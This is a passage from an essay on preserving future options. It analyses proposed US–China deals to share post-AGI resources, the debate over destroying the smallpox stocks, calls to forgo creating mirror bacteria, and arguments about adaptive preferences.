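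Another concerns how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space turns out to be open to private owners and 10 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob dislikes risk. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich case, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he prefers having 70 or 18 to having 100 or 10.

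People can also trade over disputed moral questions. For example, Ava might think there is a 10% chance that a moral theory is true, and that if it is, resources would do 100 times as much good. She can offer a partner who doesn't care about the question 6 units if the theory proves false, in return for his 50 units if it proves true. He gains slightly on average, and by her own standards she nearly doubles the good she expects to do. They would need a judge they both trust, and Moorhouse suggests a future AI model that has passed fairness tests they agreed on beforehand. This kind of trade seems the least practical of the three, since people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about what counts as good reasoning about it.

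### Dividing 10,000 units

Moorhouse's main example is a deal between the United States and China, each of which now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way everywhere and keep doing so. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, each will have 5,000.

At even odds the gamble averages 5,000.5 units, so a government that cared only about the average would have no reason to sign. Moorhouse assumes instead that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a government, so that the value of *r* units is log₁₀ *r*. Winning is then worth 4 and losing 0, so an even chance of each is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, and the deal offers fifty times that many units.

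Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins. The race is worth 4*p* to the United States, and an even split is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, so it accepts the split if *p* is at most about 0.925. The race is worth 4(1 − *p*) to China, so China accepts if *p* is at least about 0.075. When *p* is between those values, both prefer an even split to the race.

Moorhouse assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. They may not, because satellite images can reveal a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out. In Moorhouse's example, however, the governments could still reach an agreement even if both were quite overconfident. If each were 90% sure of winning, each would value its gamble at only 3,981 units and so would still accept 5,000. Two equally confident governments could agree on a division unless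 each were more than about 92.5% sure of winning.

The assumption about how governments value resources matters more. A government that wanted to spread its ideology to as many star systems as possible might value 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, in which case it would gain nothing by insuring.

### Why the gain shrinks as the powers learn

Each side has a minimum it will accept, equal to the certain amount that it values as much as its gamble. Whatever is left after both minimums is the gain they can divide:

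| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A side that is behind has reason not to wait for better odds, even though news can make the odds more even as well as less. If both sides are reasoning well, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, since they would already have adjusted their estimate. And the amount left to divide falls faster as the odds become lopsided than it rises as they even out, so news reduces it on average. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance, and the next piece of news will change this to 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The amount left to divide is 6,016 today. After the news, it would be either about 8,409 or nothing, an average of about 4,200.

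The leader may still want to wait for better terms. Moorhouse answers that the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share now, and that both would do better by agreeing to this than by waiting.

These figures overstate the loss from a short delay, however. Suppose the powers start at even odds and wait for news that will give one of them a 90% chance. They then sign, and each takes its minimum plus half of what is left, so the leader gets 6,989 units and the other 3,011. Before the news arrives, an even chance of those two amounts is worth as much to each power as about 4,590 units for certain, only 8% less than the 5,000 each could have had by signing at once. If they wait until one has won, they lose 98%. In this example, they have a strong reason to sign before the race is decided but only a weak reason to sign this year, and a delay could leave both better off if they used it to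 write much better terms. Waiting is still risky because nobody knows how suddenly one side might pull ahead.

The same reasoning applies within a country. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that almost all Americans would now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain such power from AI, those people will work harder to keep their chance at it.

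### Promises that the winner could break

The most serious objection is that the winner would have no reason to keep the agreement, since no court can hold the United States or China to it as a court can hold an insurer to a policy. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve this, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

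Fearon shows that a failure of this kind can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and aims. If a state expects to weaken relative to its rival, and the decline is large compared with the harm from fighting, it may do better to attack now than to accept what the rival will later demand. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would clearly have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

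Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convincingly promise not to use advanced AI to threaten its rivals' survival. They identify two difficulties. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The people who make the promise may also be replaced, or may change their minds once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest think the promise would be easier to make convincing if rivals doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, because they would need less reassurance.

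Moorhouse offers several remedies. The two powers could grow at the same pace, each monitoring the other, as satellites and inspections did for the nuclear arms treaties, and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if no single violation could be decisive, a condition the gunslingers lack. Each power could put AI systems in charge of punishing violations, including its own, in a far more precise version of the Soviet Dead Hand. The two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the treaty, or merge so many functions that neither could manage alone, as the members of the European Union have partly done. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. Each remedy would also require a government to trust an untested machine with its survival.

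He also suggests making the deal more modest, and his own numbers support this idea more strongly than he makes clear. Suppose the winner promises the loser only part of the 10,000 units, and the odds are even:

| Loser's share | Winner has | Loser has | Equally good certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 995 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

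A promise of one-tenth raises the value of the gamble thirtyfold, because it removes the worst result. It would also give the winner much less reason to cheat than a promise of half would. A winner with 9,000 units would gain only a ninth more by breaking its word, whereas one with 5,000 would double its holdings.

### Rash terms and people outside the deal

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal agreed within 15 months on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the Americas and weren't sure that Columbus had found a new continent. Governments that divided the solar system in a hurry might know even less about what they were trading.

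Moorhouse takes this worry seriously. He is less concerned about people who turn out to be unlucky than about people who would later see that they had reasoned poorly from the start. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

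He proposes safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to pass a test showing that they understand what they are giving up. Judges, perhaps with help from AI, could void a deal if one party had clearly misjudged it given what people knew at the time. The law could cap what anyone stakes at, say, 10% of their eventual claim to future resources. The cap seems the most reliable safeguard, because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to define wisdom or to distinguish an honest mistake from regret over losing.

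None of the safeguards protects people who have no part in the deal. The inhabitants of the Americas had no say over the line that Spain and Portugal drew. Moorhouse argues that early deals improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else, but a treaty that gave half of all future resources to each of two governments would leave nothing for India or Nigeria. He could reply that those countries would also get nothing if a single winner took everything, and that they might find it easier to live with two great powers than with one. That is true if the only alternative is a race that somebody wins outright, but it doesn't show that two governments may divide resources that belong to neither of them when they could have included other countries in the deal.

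Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post introducing the paper, proposed other bargains. One worried that two rival blocs spreading through space might threaten or fight each other, and preferred a joint superintelligence in which both countries had influence. Michael Dickens thought that if the two governments could cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to build it safely. Moorhouse's example cannot settle whether the governments should do this, because it leaves out the chance that superintelligence ruins both sides.

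### Successors and temporary commitments

Most of the people who would live under such a treaty have not been born. Thomas Jefferson thought no generation could bind the next. "The earth belongs always to the living generation," he wrote to James Madison, and he concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill cites Jefferson in support of his own proposal for explicitly temporary commitments, under which major new laws and institutions would lapse unless people renewed them. Each might last 20 years or, in case AI brought centuries of change in a few months, until computers had performed a certain amount of work.

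MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Other countries joined the United States more readily because the first terms were temporary. States seem to use end dates for this purpose in treaties generally. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of treaties, found that states were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk.

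But an agreement can stop working as insurance if it has an end date. If the powers agree to share equally for 20 years and one of them pulls far ahead in the tenth year, it can demand nearly everything at renewal. With a 99% chance of winning a new race, it would accept no less than 9,120 of the 10,000 units. Moorhouse adds that both sides might race for the stronger position as the date approached, and the agreement might collapse before it expired. MacAskill warns that people could waste huge resources competing for influence over a renewal.

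Temporary terms suit questions on which people expect to become wiser, such as what rights AI systems should have, but they don't suit a promise to protect the losing side, which must still hold when the winner most wants to end it. A treaty could guarantee each side a lasting minimum and leave the use of space to short agreements. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a cautious start in which a world convention adopts a constitution for one year and then decides how much longer it needs. One commenter objected that a series of ever longer constitutions might be a gradual form of lock-in.

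In a comment on the forum post, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed settling even less in advance. If later judges can void a badly conceived deal, perhaps they could also work out its terms. The parties would now agree only on the general principles of an exchange and trust wiser people, or wiser AI systems, to apply them fairly. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* surveys legal tools for a similar approach, in which the parties set standards now and agree to accept some later decisions made within those standards by others who know more. Leaving the terms open would reduce the risk of rash ones and give successors a part in the agreement. But it would also make enforcement harder, because a winner can bend a vague principle more easily than a fixed percentage, and the loser would have very little protection if the winner also appointed the judges.

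A commenter on another copy of the post went further and doubted that such deals have to be made early. Some future decision-makers might ask what bargain they would have struck before knowing who would gain power, and honour it without having signed anything. This would be like homeowners whose houses never burned compensating those whose houses did, without an insurance contract. The commenter conceded that there is no guarantee everyone will act this way by the time it matters. A power that expects its opponent to do so needs no treaty, but relying on that expectation would be unwise.

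### Choosing which option to lose

A government that signs the deal gives up the option of taking everything if it wins. Refusing keeps that option but gives up the chance to insure against losing, because no such insurance is available once the winner is known. The government can't keep both options, so it can't follow advice to keep every option open. Comparing the sets of options by containment doesn't help either, because neither set contains the other.

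Moorhouse chooses between the options by their likely results. He thinks a world with two powers would be more diverse than a world with one, so people could compare different ways of living, leave a bad system for a better one, and trade with those who hold other values. The agreement to share power would therefore take one very large option from the winner and keep many smaller ones available to everyone else. This lets MacAskill consistently recommend both keeping options open and promising early to share power, but he and Moorhouse are then choosing options for what people will probably do with them.

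Someone who values options for their own sake would find it harder to decide. If a country's options grow in proportion to its resources, two countries with 5,000 units each have about as many options in total as one country with 10,000. The deal mainly changes who has the options, and a principle about only how many options to conserve gives no reason to care about that.

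## Smallpox stocks, mirror bacteria and technologies closed to successors

A treaty that divided the future between two powers would leave nearly every option available to someone, but other agreements would take an option away from everyone, including people not yet born. Governments have argued for more than forty years about whether to do this by destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, and since 2024 biologists have proposed closing off the option of making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

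### The last official stocks of smallpox

Smallpox killed up to 30% of people who caught it, and about 300 million people in the twentieth century, as Asher (2026) reports in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*. Most people thought eradication was impossible until a few years before it happened, according to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*. The World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states vote, confirmed the eradication in 1980. Two official stocks of live virus remain, in high-security laboratories in the United States and Russia.

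In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying the smallpox stocks. It then postponed the date, and its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention". The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011) describes a later dispute. The United States and Russia wanted to wait five more years before setting a date, while Iran led the countries that demanded immediate destruction. The Assembly settled on a three-year delay and has still not set a date.

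Those who would destroy the stocks argue that the virus could escape or fall into the wrong hands, and that few people are now immune because vaccination has stopped. They add that scientists have the virus's full genome sequence and can make vaccines without the live virus. A review that WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, but WHO's own advisory committee was less sure. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by a network of health campaigners, recounts that by 2019 the committee had judged that nobody needed live virus for vaccines beyond the studies already approved. Its members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it but thought it was still necessary for developing antiviral drugs.

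Those who would keep the stocks reply that other samples may exist. In 2014, workers at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. If an unknown sample caused an outbreak, doctors would want better drugs than they have now. WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024) records the American position that the stocks should be destroyed only when the world can respond strongly to an outbreak and no longer needs them to improve treatments.

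This resembles the case for leaving the river wild until people know what it is worth. But the planner of the dam expected her answer by a certain time, whereas nobody has said how much preparedness would be enough, so governments can always conclude that they need more. Each postponement also seems to add little risk on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the stocks have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 10 million people. Keeping them would then cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year, and the chance of an outbreak over 45 years would be about 1 in 220. Keeping them would be worthwhile only if the research saved more than 1,000 lives a year on average.

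The research may have benefits that nobody predicted. A WHO official told the same 2024 meeting that before the pandemic people had generally considered the smallpox family of viruses harmless and had pressed WHO to cut back its work on them. In 2022 mpox, a related disease, spread around the world, and many countries used vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox. Switzerland objected to discussing the two diseases together because they call for different research and treatment. The objection seems fair, since mpox shows that studying this family of viruses is useful, but not that anyone needs to keep its most dangerous member.

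Two countries control the stocks, but an outbreak could reach any country. Thailand, which favours destroying them, proposed that countries that want to keep the virus pay for cheap vaccines and treatments for developing countries. This would at least give the people who bear the risk some of the benefits.

The dispute is no closer to an end. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, with another review to follow, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the United States had completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. WHO inspectors still visited the American laboratory that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction. But if the Assembly now voted for destruction, one of the two countries that would have to carry it out would not be a WHO member. In 2018,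 Canadian researchers reported that they had synthesised a related virus, horsepox, which weakened the claim that destroying the stocks would be final.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would have all of these molecules reversed. They could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, but scientists might one day make them in a laboratory.

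In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to do so, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise mirror-image ones, and mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them, so they could spread like an invasive species. Medicines might protect some people, but they could not protect whole ecosystems.

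Adamala and colleagues see few benefits to weigh against this. Individual mirror molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Designers could try to make a mirror organism that cannot survive outside a laboratory, but once it existed, other people could remove the safeguards. The scientists therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want funders to refuse such projects and governments to consider restricting a few of the steps that lead most directly to mirror organisms. They recommend no new limits on most work with mirror molecules.

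Other scientists and institutions mostly took the warning seriously. Two of the scientists who wrote it reported in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California. The two scientists also said they knew of no remaining project to create mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and accessible to more people (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which RAND published in November, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

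The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. In a *Nature* article, Zhu (2025) argues that it would be premature for governments to stop this research. His group took nearly four years to make one protein fragment, and a bacterium has hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which nobody has described. He agrees that people should not create anything that could endanger human health or the environment. But he thinks there will still be time to write rules after someone has assembled an ordinary living cell from separate parts, which would be much easier than building a mirror one.

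Zhu and the scientists who issued the warning therefore disagree mainly about the research that comes before a mirror organism. One disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu's group has been working on a simplified one since 2016, and he expects it to speed up drug discovery. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome.

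### Options that end other options

The argument for closing some options is that if anyone used them, everyone else would have almost none left. If mirror bacteria killed most plants and animals, for example, later people could not farm, study or govern themselves as they chose. Someone who wants successors to have many options may therefore have to close off options like this one.

Suppose each generation has 100 options, and there is a 5% chance per generation that somebody will use one of them in a way that leaves later generations with none. If people keep all 100, the next generation can expect 95 on average, and the one after it about 90. If they remove the dangerous one, every generation has 99. Even someone who cared only about the number of options would remove it, as long as she counted later generations' options too.

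The danger grows with the number of people who could use a dangerous option. If each of ten laboratories has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 1%. With a thousand such laboratories, the chance is 63%, so care by almost everyone would make little difference.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a similar argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 article in *Wired* magazine. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he thought small groups or individuals might become able to use these newer technologies with little more than knowledge. The technologies' products might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread without limit. Joy proposed "relinquishment",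 his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care, and no one knows how to un-invent a technology.

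His main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Some people would use the bombs, and cities would soon be destroyed. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless certain present conditions change. Governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, nations can't reliably solve global problems together, and among billions of people there are always a few who would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

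Mirror bacteria would fit this description if the 2024 warning is right and they become easy to make. Smallpox fits it less well. An outbreak could kill millions, but vaccination has eradicated the disease once and could presumably do so again, so most of humanity's other options would remain. The case for destroying the stocks therefore has to depend on an ordinary comparison of lives saved and lives risked.

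### Lost benefits and mistaken fears

People who close off a technology also lose what they could have done with it, including ways to defend themselves. Zhu expects research on mirror molecules to lead to drugs that last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, enzymes that break down plastic, and tools for detecting and destroying mirror organisms if anyone ever made them. In a similar objection to Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that people should give up some narrow applications but argued that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

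These objections count strongly against banning all mirror biology, but hardly at all against banning only mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror organisms, and say that neither requires building a mirror organism. It is still hard to decide where the permitted work should end.

*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of barriers at which research toward mirror bacteria would stop while scientists and the public reconsidered the risks and benefits. One barrier could be set at the mirror ribosome, and another at enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane. The five contributors, two of whom signed the 2024 warning, agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. But they worry that people will read the warning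 either as allowing everything up to the last step or as forbidding any research that might someday help.

Some people think a barrier should be clear enough that nobody could cross it by accident. In medicine, the line between changing a patient's own cells and making changes her children would inherit has lasted about fifty years. A line between serious and minor diseases would be much weaker, because people disagree about which conditions are serious, and doctors could move gradually from one to the next.

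A ban could also rest on a mistake, because all claims about mirror bacteria are predictions. Zhu points out that the sugars on their surface might provoke a stronger immune response than we would expect from experiments on single mirror proteins. He also raises the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed in nature unnoticed, which would be somewhat reassuring.

How far such doubts should weaken the case for a ban depends on what people would gain if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Suppose harmless mirror bacteria would be worth 1 unit and dangerous ones would cost 10,000. If *p* is the chance that they are dangerous, creating them has an expected value of

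(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10,000,

which is negative if *p* is more than about 1 in 10,000. A sceptic would have to be almost certain of their safety. If harmless ones would be worth 5,000 units, creating them would be a bad bet only if *p* were above one in three. This is why bans on superintelligence, which might bring enormous benefits, raise a harder question.

Zhu objects that if remote possibilities justified a halt to basic research, they would justify precautions against dangers throughout biology, chemistry, physics and computer science. This would be a good objection to an argument based only on the size of the disaster, but the case against mirror bacteria also relies on how little anyone would gain from them. Few fields of research combine such a large possible loss with such a small expected gain. The objection is somewhat stronger when a ban covers earlier steps that are useful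 for making drugs.

People may also be able to correct a mistaken ban without taking the risk it was meant to prevent. In Charlier's example of genetically modified organisms, only an irreversible release could show whether they were safe. With mirror bacteria, experiments on separate mirror molecules could show whether immune systems respond better than the 2024 analysis suggests. But those experiments could not show how a whole organism would behave in the wild, so the evidence might always fall short of "compelling".

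### Enforcing a ban

Barriers work for scientists who want to respect them. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Evans and colleagues give too little attention to people who would deliberately make mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe. Research that stops at a barrier still leaves such people with less work to do.

A legal ban has the same weakness if nobody can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Joy recognised that relinquishment would require verification, which would conflict with privacy and companies' trade secrets.

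Bostrom concludes that if ordinary people could destroy cities, governments could prevent it only by knowing what everyone was doing. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, computers search the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in at once. He acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant and does not simply recommend it, but he thinks it would be the lesser evil if the only alternative were devastation.

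The surveillance could itself close off many options, since it would give a dictatorship the means to stay in power. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of devastation from 0.2% to 0.05% but added a 0.1% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the system would be barely worth having, and a slightly higher chance of tyranny would reverse that judgment. Nobody can estimate such figures well enough to rely on a difference that small.

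Nothing of the kind is necessary yet for mirror bacteria. Only a few well-equipped laboratories could make progress towards them, and Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of certain specialised materials. Governments can watch a few hundred customers without recording everyone's conversations. If the work becomes cheap and familiar, a ban will require governments to watch many more people, which is probably the best argument for acting early. Zhu's plan to wait for a checkpoint allows more research in the meantime, but it could leave governments with a larger task and less time to do it.

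### Repealable bans, costly destruction and permanent loss

Foreclosure can be easy to reverse, expensive to reverse or impossible to reverse:

| Foreclosure | Example | How successors could regain the option |
|---|---|---|
| Repealable ban | A law against creating mirror bacteria | Change the law and do the research |
| Costly destruction | Destroying the official smallpox stocks | Recreate the virus or find another sample |
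| Permanent loss | The extinction of a plant that nobody sampled or recorded | They could not |

If a ban on mirror bacteria turns out to be a mistake, people who repeal it in 2060 will have lost some decades of work, but they will still be able to do what the ban prevented. The loss will be permanent if mirror bacteria are released and turn out to be as dangerous as scientists have warned. A generation that is unsure should therefore prefer the ban, as long as its successors really can repeal it.

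The legal power to repeal a ban does not guarantee that successors will be able to use it. If the ban also forbids the research that could show the danger to be small, they will never find a reason to change the rule. Skills can also disappear, and a monitoring agency may resist giving up its powers. A ban on mirror organisms that permits most work on mirror molecules keeps repeal possible in practice.

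A ban that is too easy to repeal gives little protection. Since a single release could be enough to cause irreversible harm, the ban has to hold in every capable country, and the most reckless government would in effect decide for all the others. An automatic end date, which MacAskill recommends for many new laws, would suit this case badly because the protection could lapse while people were distracted or quarrelling. The 2024 proposal would instead keep the prohibition in force until somebody produces good evidence against it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, which seems right when going ahead by mistake could not be undone but an unnecessary ban could be lifted later.

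The arguments for and against destroying the smallpox stocks are more evenly balanced. If other people could recreate the virus, destroying the stocks would remove less of the danger, but successors would also lose less. The main remaining reason to destroy the stocks would be to end the risk of an escape from the two laboratories, and the main reason to keep them would be the work on antiviral drugs.

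### Whether expected outcomes are enough

If an option is worth only what its holders will do with it, closing a dangerous one can be right, because with enough holders somebody is likely to use it disastrously. Removing it then raises the expected value of the whole set of options. This argument holds even if the remaining options have no value apart from their results.

Someone who thinks options have intrinsic value can reach the same conclusion by counting options, as in the example with 100 options, provided she treats conservation as a goal to advance over time rather than a rule against ever removing an option. Weiss's principle allows this because it forbids only restricting successors' options "unduly". But the case of mirror bacteria can't show which view is correct, since a disaster would destroy both people's options and their welfare.

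Another reason not to create mirror bacteria is that most of the people endangered never agreed to the risk. This could matter even if the expected benefits somewhat exceeded the expected harm. But this objection is about consent, not about preserving options. It would apply equally to a factory that endangered its neighbours but took away none of their options unless something went wrong.

A case like that of the two fasting women separates the value of an option from the value of its outcomes. Suppose a ban on mirror bacteria lapses through a clerical error that nobody ever notices, and no one tries to make the organisms. People are now legally free to do one more thing, but it would be strange to envy them for that.

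## Plastic trees and people who do not miss what they lost

Few people would miss the option of making mirror bacteria, but people can also stop missing things that earlier generations loved. In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County officials put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the middle of a main road, where construction had left too little soil for living ones. In the 1973 *Science* article "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", the planning scholar Martin Krieger guessed that there was very little wrong with them. He argued that since people learn to want rare landscapes, they could also learn to enjoy landscapes that are cheap to provide.

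The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, an essay first published in 1974. He accepted that a careful analyst could take account of anything people want, including wilderness, but objected that public choices also shape what people want. An analyst who ignores this is like someone shooting at a moving target without noticing that it is tied to his own arm. Tribe thought freedom means choosing "what we shall want, what we shall value", not just following the wants one happens to have.

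As a remedy, Tribe proposed recognising rights in natural objects. That would protect a forest for its own sake, whether or not anyone had the option of walking in it, so the proposal doesn't help show that options matter. His point about freedom is more relevant, because planners who train people to like plastic have made a choice for them. But parents and schools also shape what children want, and hardly anyone thinks that all of them do wrong.

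Krieger's article therefore suggests an objection to conserving options. If later people's wants fit the world they inherit, those people are not harmed by lacking things they never miss. Weiss's argument that nobody can predict later generations' values doesn't refute this objection, because a generation that can shape those values can also predict them.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and walks away. Elster used the story in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983. He calls a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting her wants to what is available. A utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since it doesn't want them. Elster answers that the fox lost interest only because it believed it couldn't have the grapes,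 so its lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from it.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied this idea to poverty. Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water but did not think their conditions unhealthy until a government programme reached them. According to *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cases like these are a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing. Sen and Nussbaum would instead look at capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be.

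Capabilities are a kind of option, and the women Nussbaum described lacked food and clean water as well as the option of having them. Their case shows that contented people can be badly off, but not that a well-fed person is worse off for lacking an option she would never have used.

Elster proposed a test for whether people have formed their wants freely. A want fails if a change in what is available would reverse it, so that someone prefers *x* to *y* when she can't have *y*, and *y* to *x* when she can. The fox fails if it would rather go without the grapes while they are out of reach but eat them once they are within reach. Elster distinguished this from learning. Suppose a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he prefers the country again as soon as he moves back, his wants have merely adapted, but if he still prefers the city, he may have learned something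 about it.

The test can wrongly fail some people and wrongly pass others. A violinist who loses a finger and takes up teaching with enthusiasm would fail if she would return to the stage once a surgeon repaired her hand, though her new enthusiasm seems entirely sensible. People whose circumstances have permanently changed what they want would pass, so the most thorough conditioning would look like learning.

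The test is also hard to apply to a whole society. To find out whether people raised among plastic trees would prefer real ones, someone has to be able to offer them real ones. Keeping a few forests therefore has an instrumental benefit that Krieger's argument leaves out, because later generations can use them to check whether they are content with plastic only because they know nothing else.

### When adapting makes sense

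Everybody gives up some wants because they are out of reach, and someone who spent a lifetime pursuing such a want would be worse off for it. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey notes that few writers would dismiss adapted wants altogether, and distinguishes sensible adaptation from sour grapes. The ancient Stoics thought fitting one's desires to the world was part of wisdom.

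The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences by arguing that what matters is whether a person endorses a want on reflection, however she came to have it. The violinist can say why teaching is worthwhile, so she has good reason to pursue it. This defense works well in ordinary cases, but less well when the process that formed someone's wants also formed the standards she uses to reflect on them. For example, the contented citizens of MacAskill's imagined dictatorship would endorse their wants as sincerely as the violinist endorses hers.

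The philosopher Serene Khader worries instead that outsiders may be too quick to decide that deprived people don't know what is good for them. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants us to treat oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices from limited options. A woman who gives her husband the best food may know that she is hungry but have concluded that she can't risk losing his support. Khader keeps the idea of an adaptive preference but limits it roughly to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. She wants aid workers to discuss these preferences with the people who hold them before trying to change anything.

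Later generations can't take part in that discussion. When people alive now say "they will be content, but wrongly", they are judging strangers whose reasons they can't hear. Krieger could fairly use Khader's warning against Tribe.

### Three countries with equally good government

Imagine three countries that are equally rich, healthy and cheerful. The people of Ashland make their own public decisions. Birchland's people let AI systems decide everything from taxes to the siting of hospitals, but could take the decisions back by a simple vote. The people of Cedarland also let AI systems decide, and they have no way of taking the decisions back, but they grew up with the arrangement and like it. The decisions turn out equally well everywhere. Whether Cedarland has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well:

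| What makes a life go well | How the countries compare |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | All equal |
| Getting what one actually wants | All equal |
| Getting what one would want after trying both systems | Depends on what people would want |
| Objective goods that include taking part in government | Ashland is best, and the other two are equal |
| Objective goods that include being able to take part | Ashland and Birchland are equal, and Cedarland is worse |

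If only pleasure matters, there is nothing to discuss, since we have assumed that everyone is equally cheerful.

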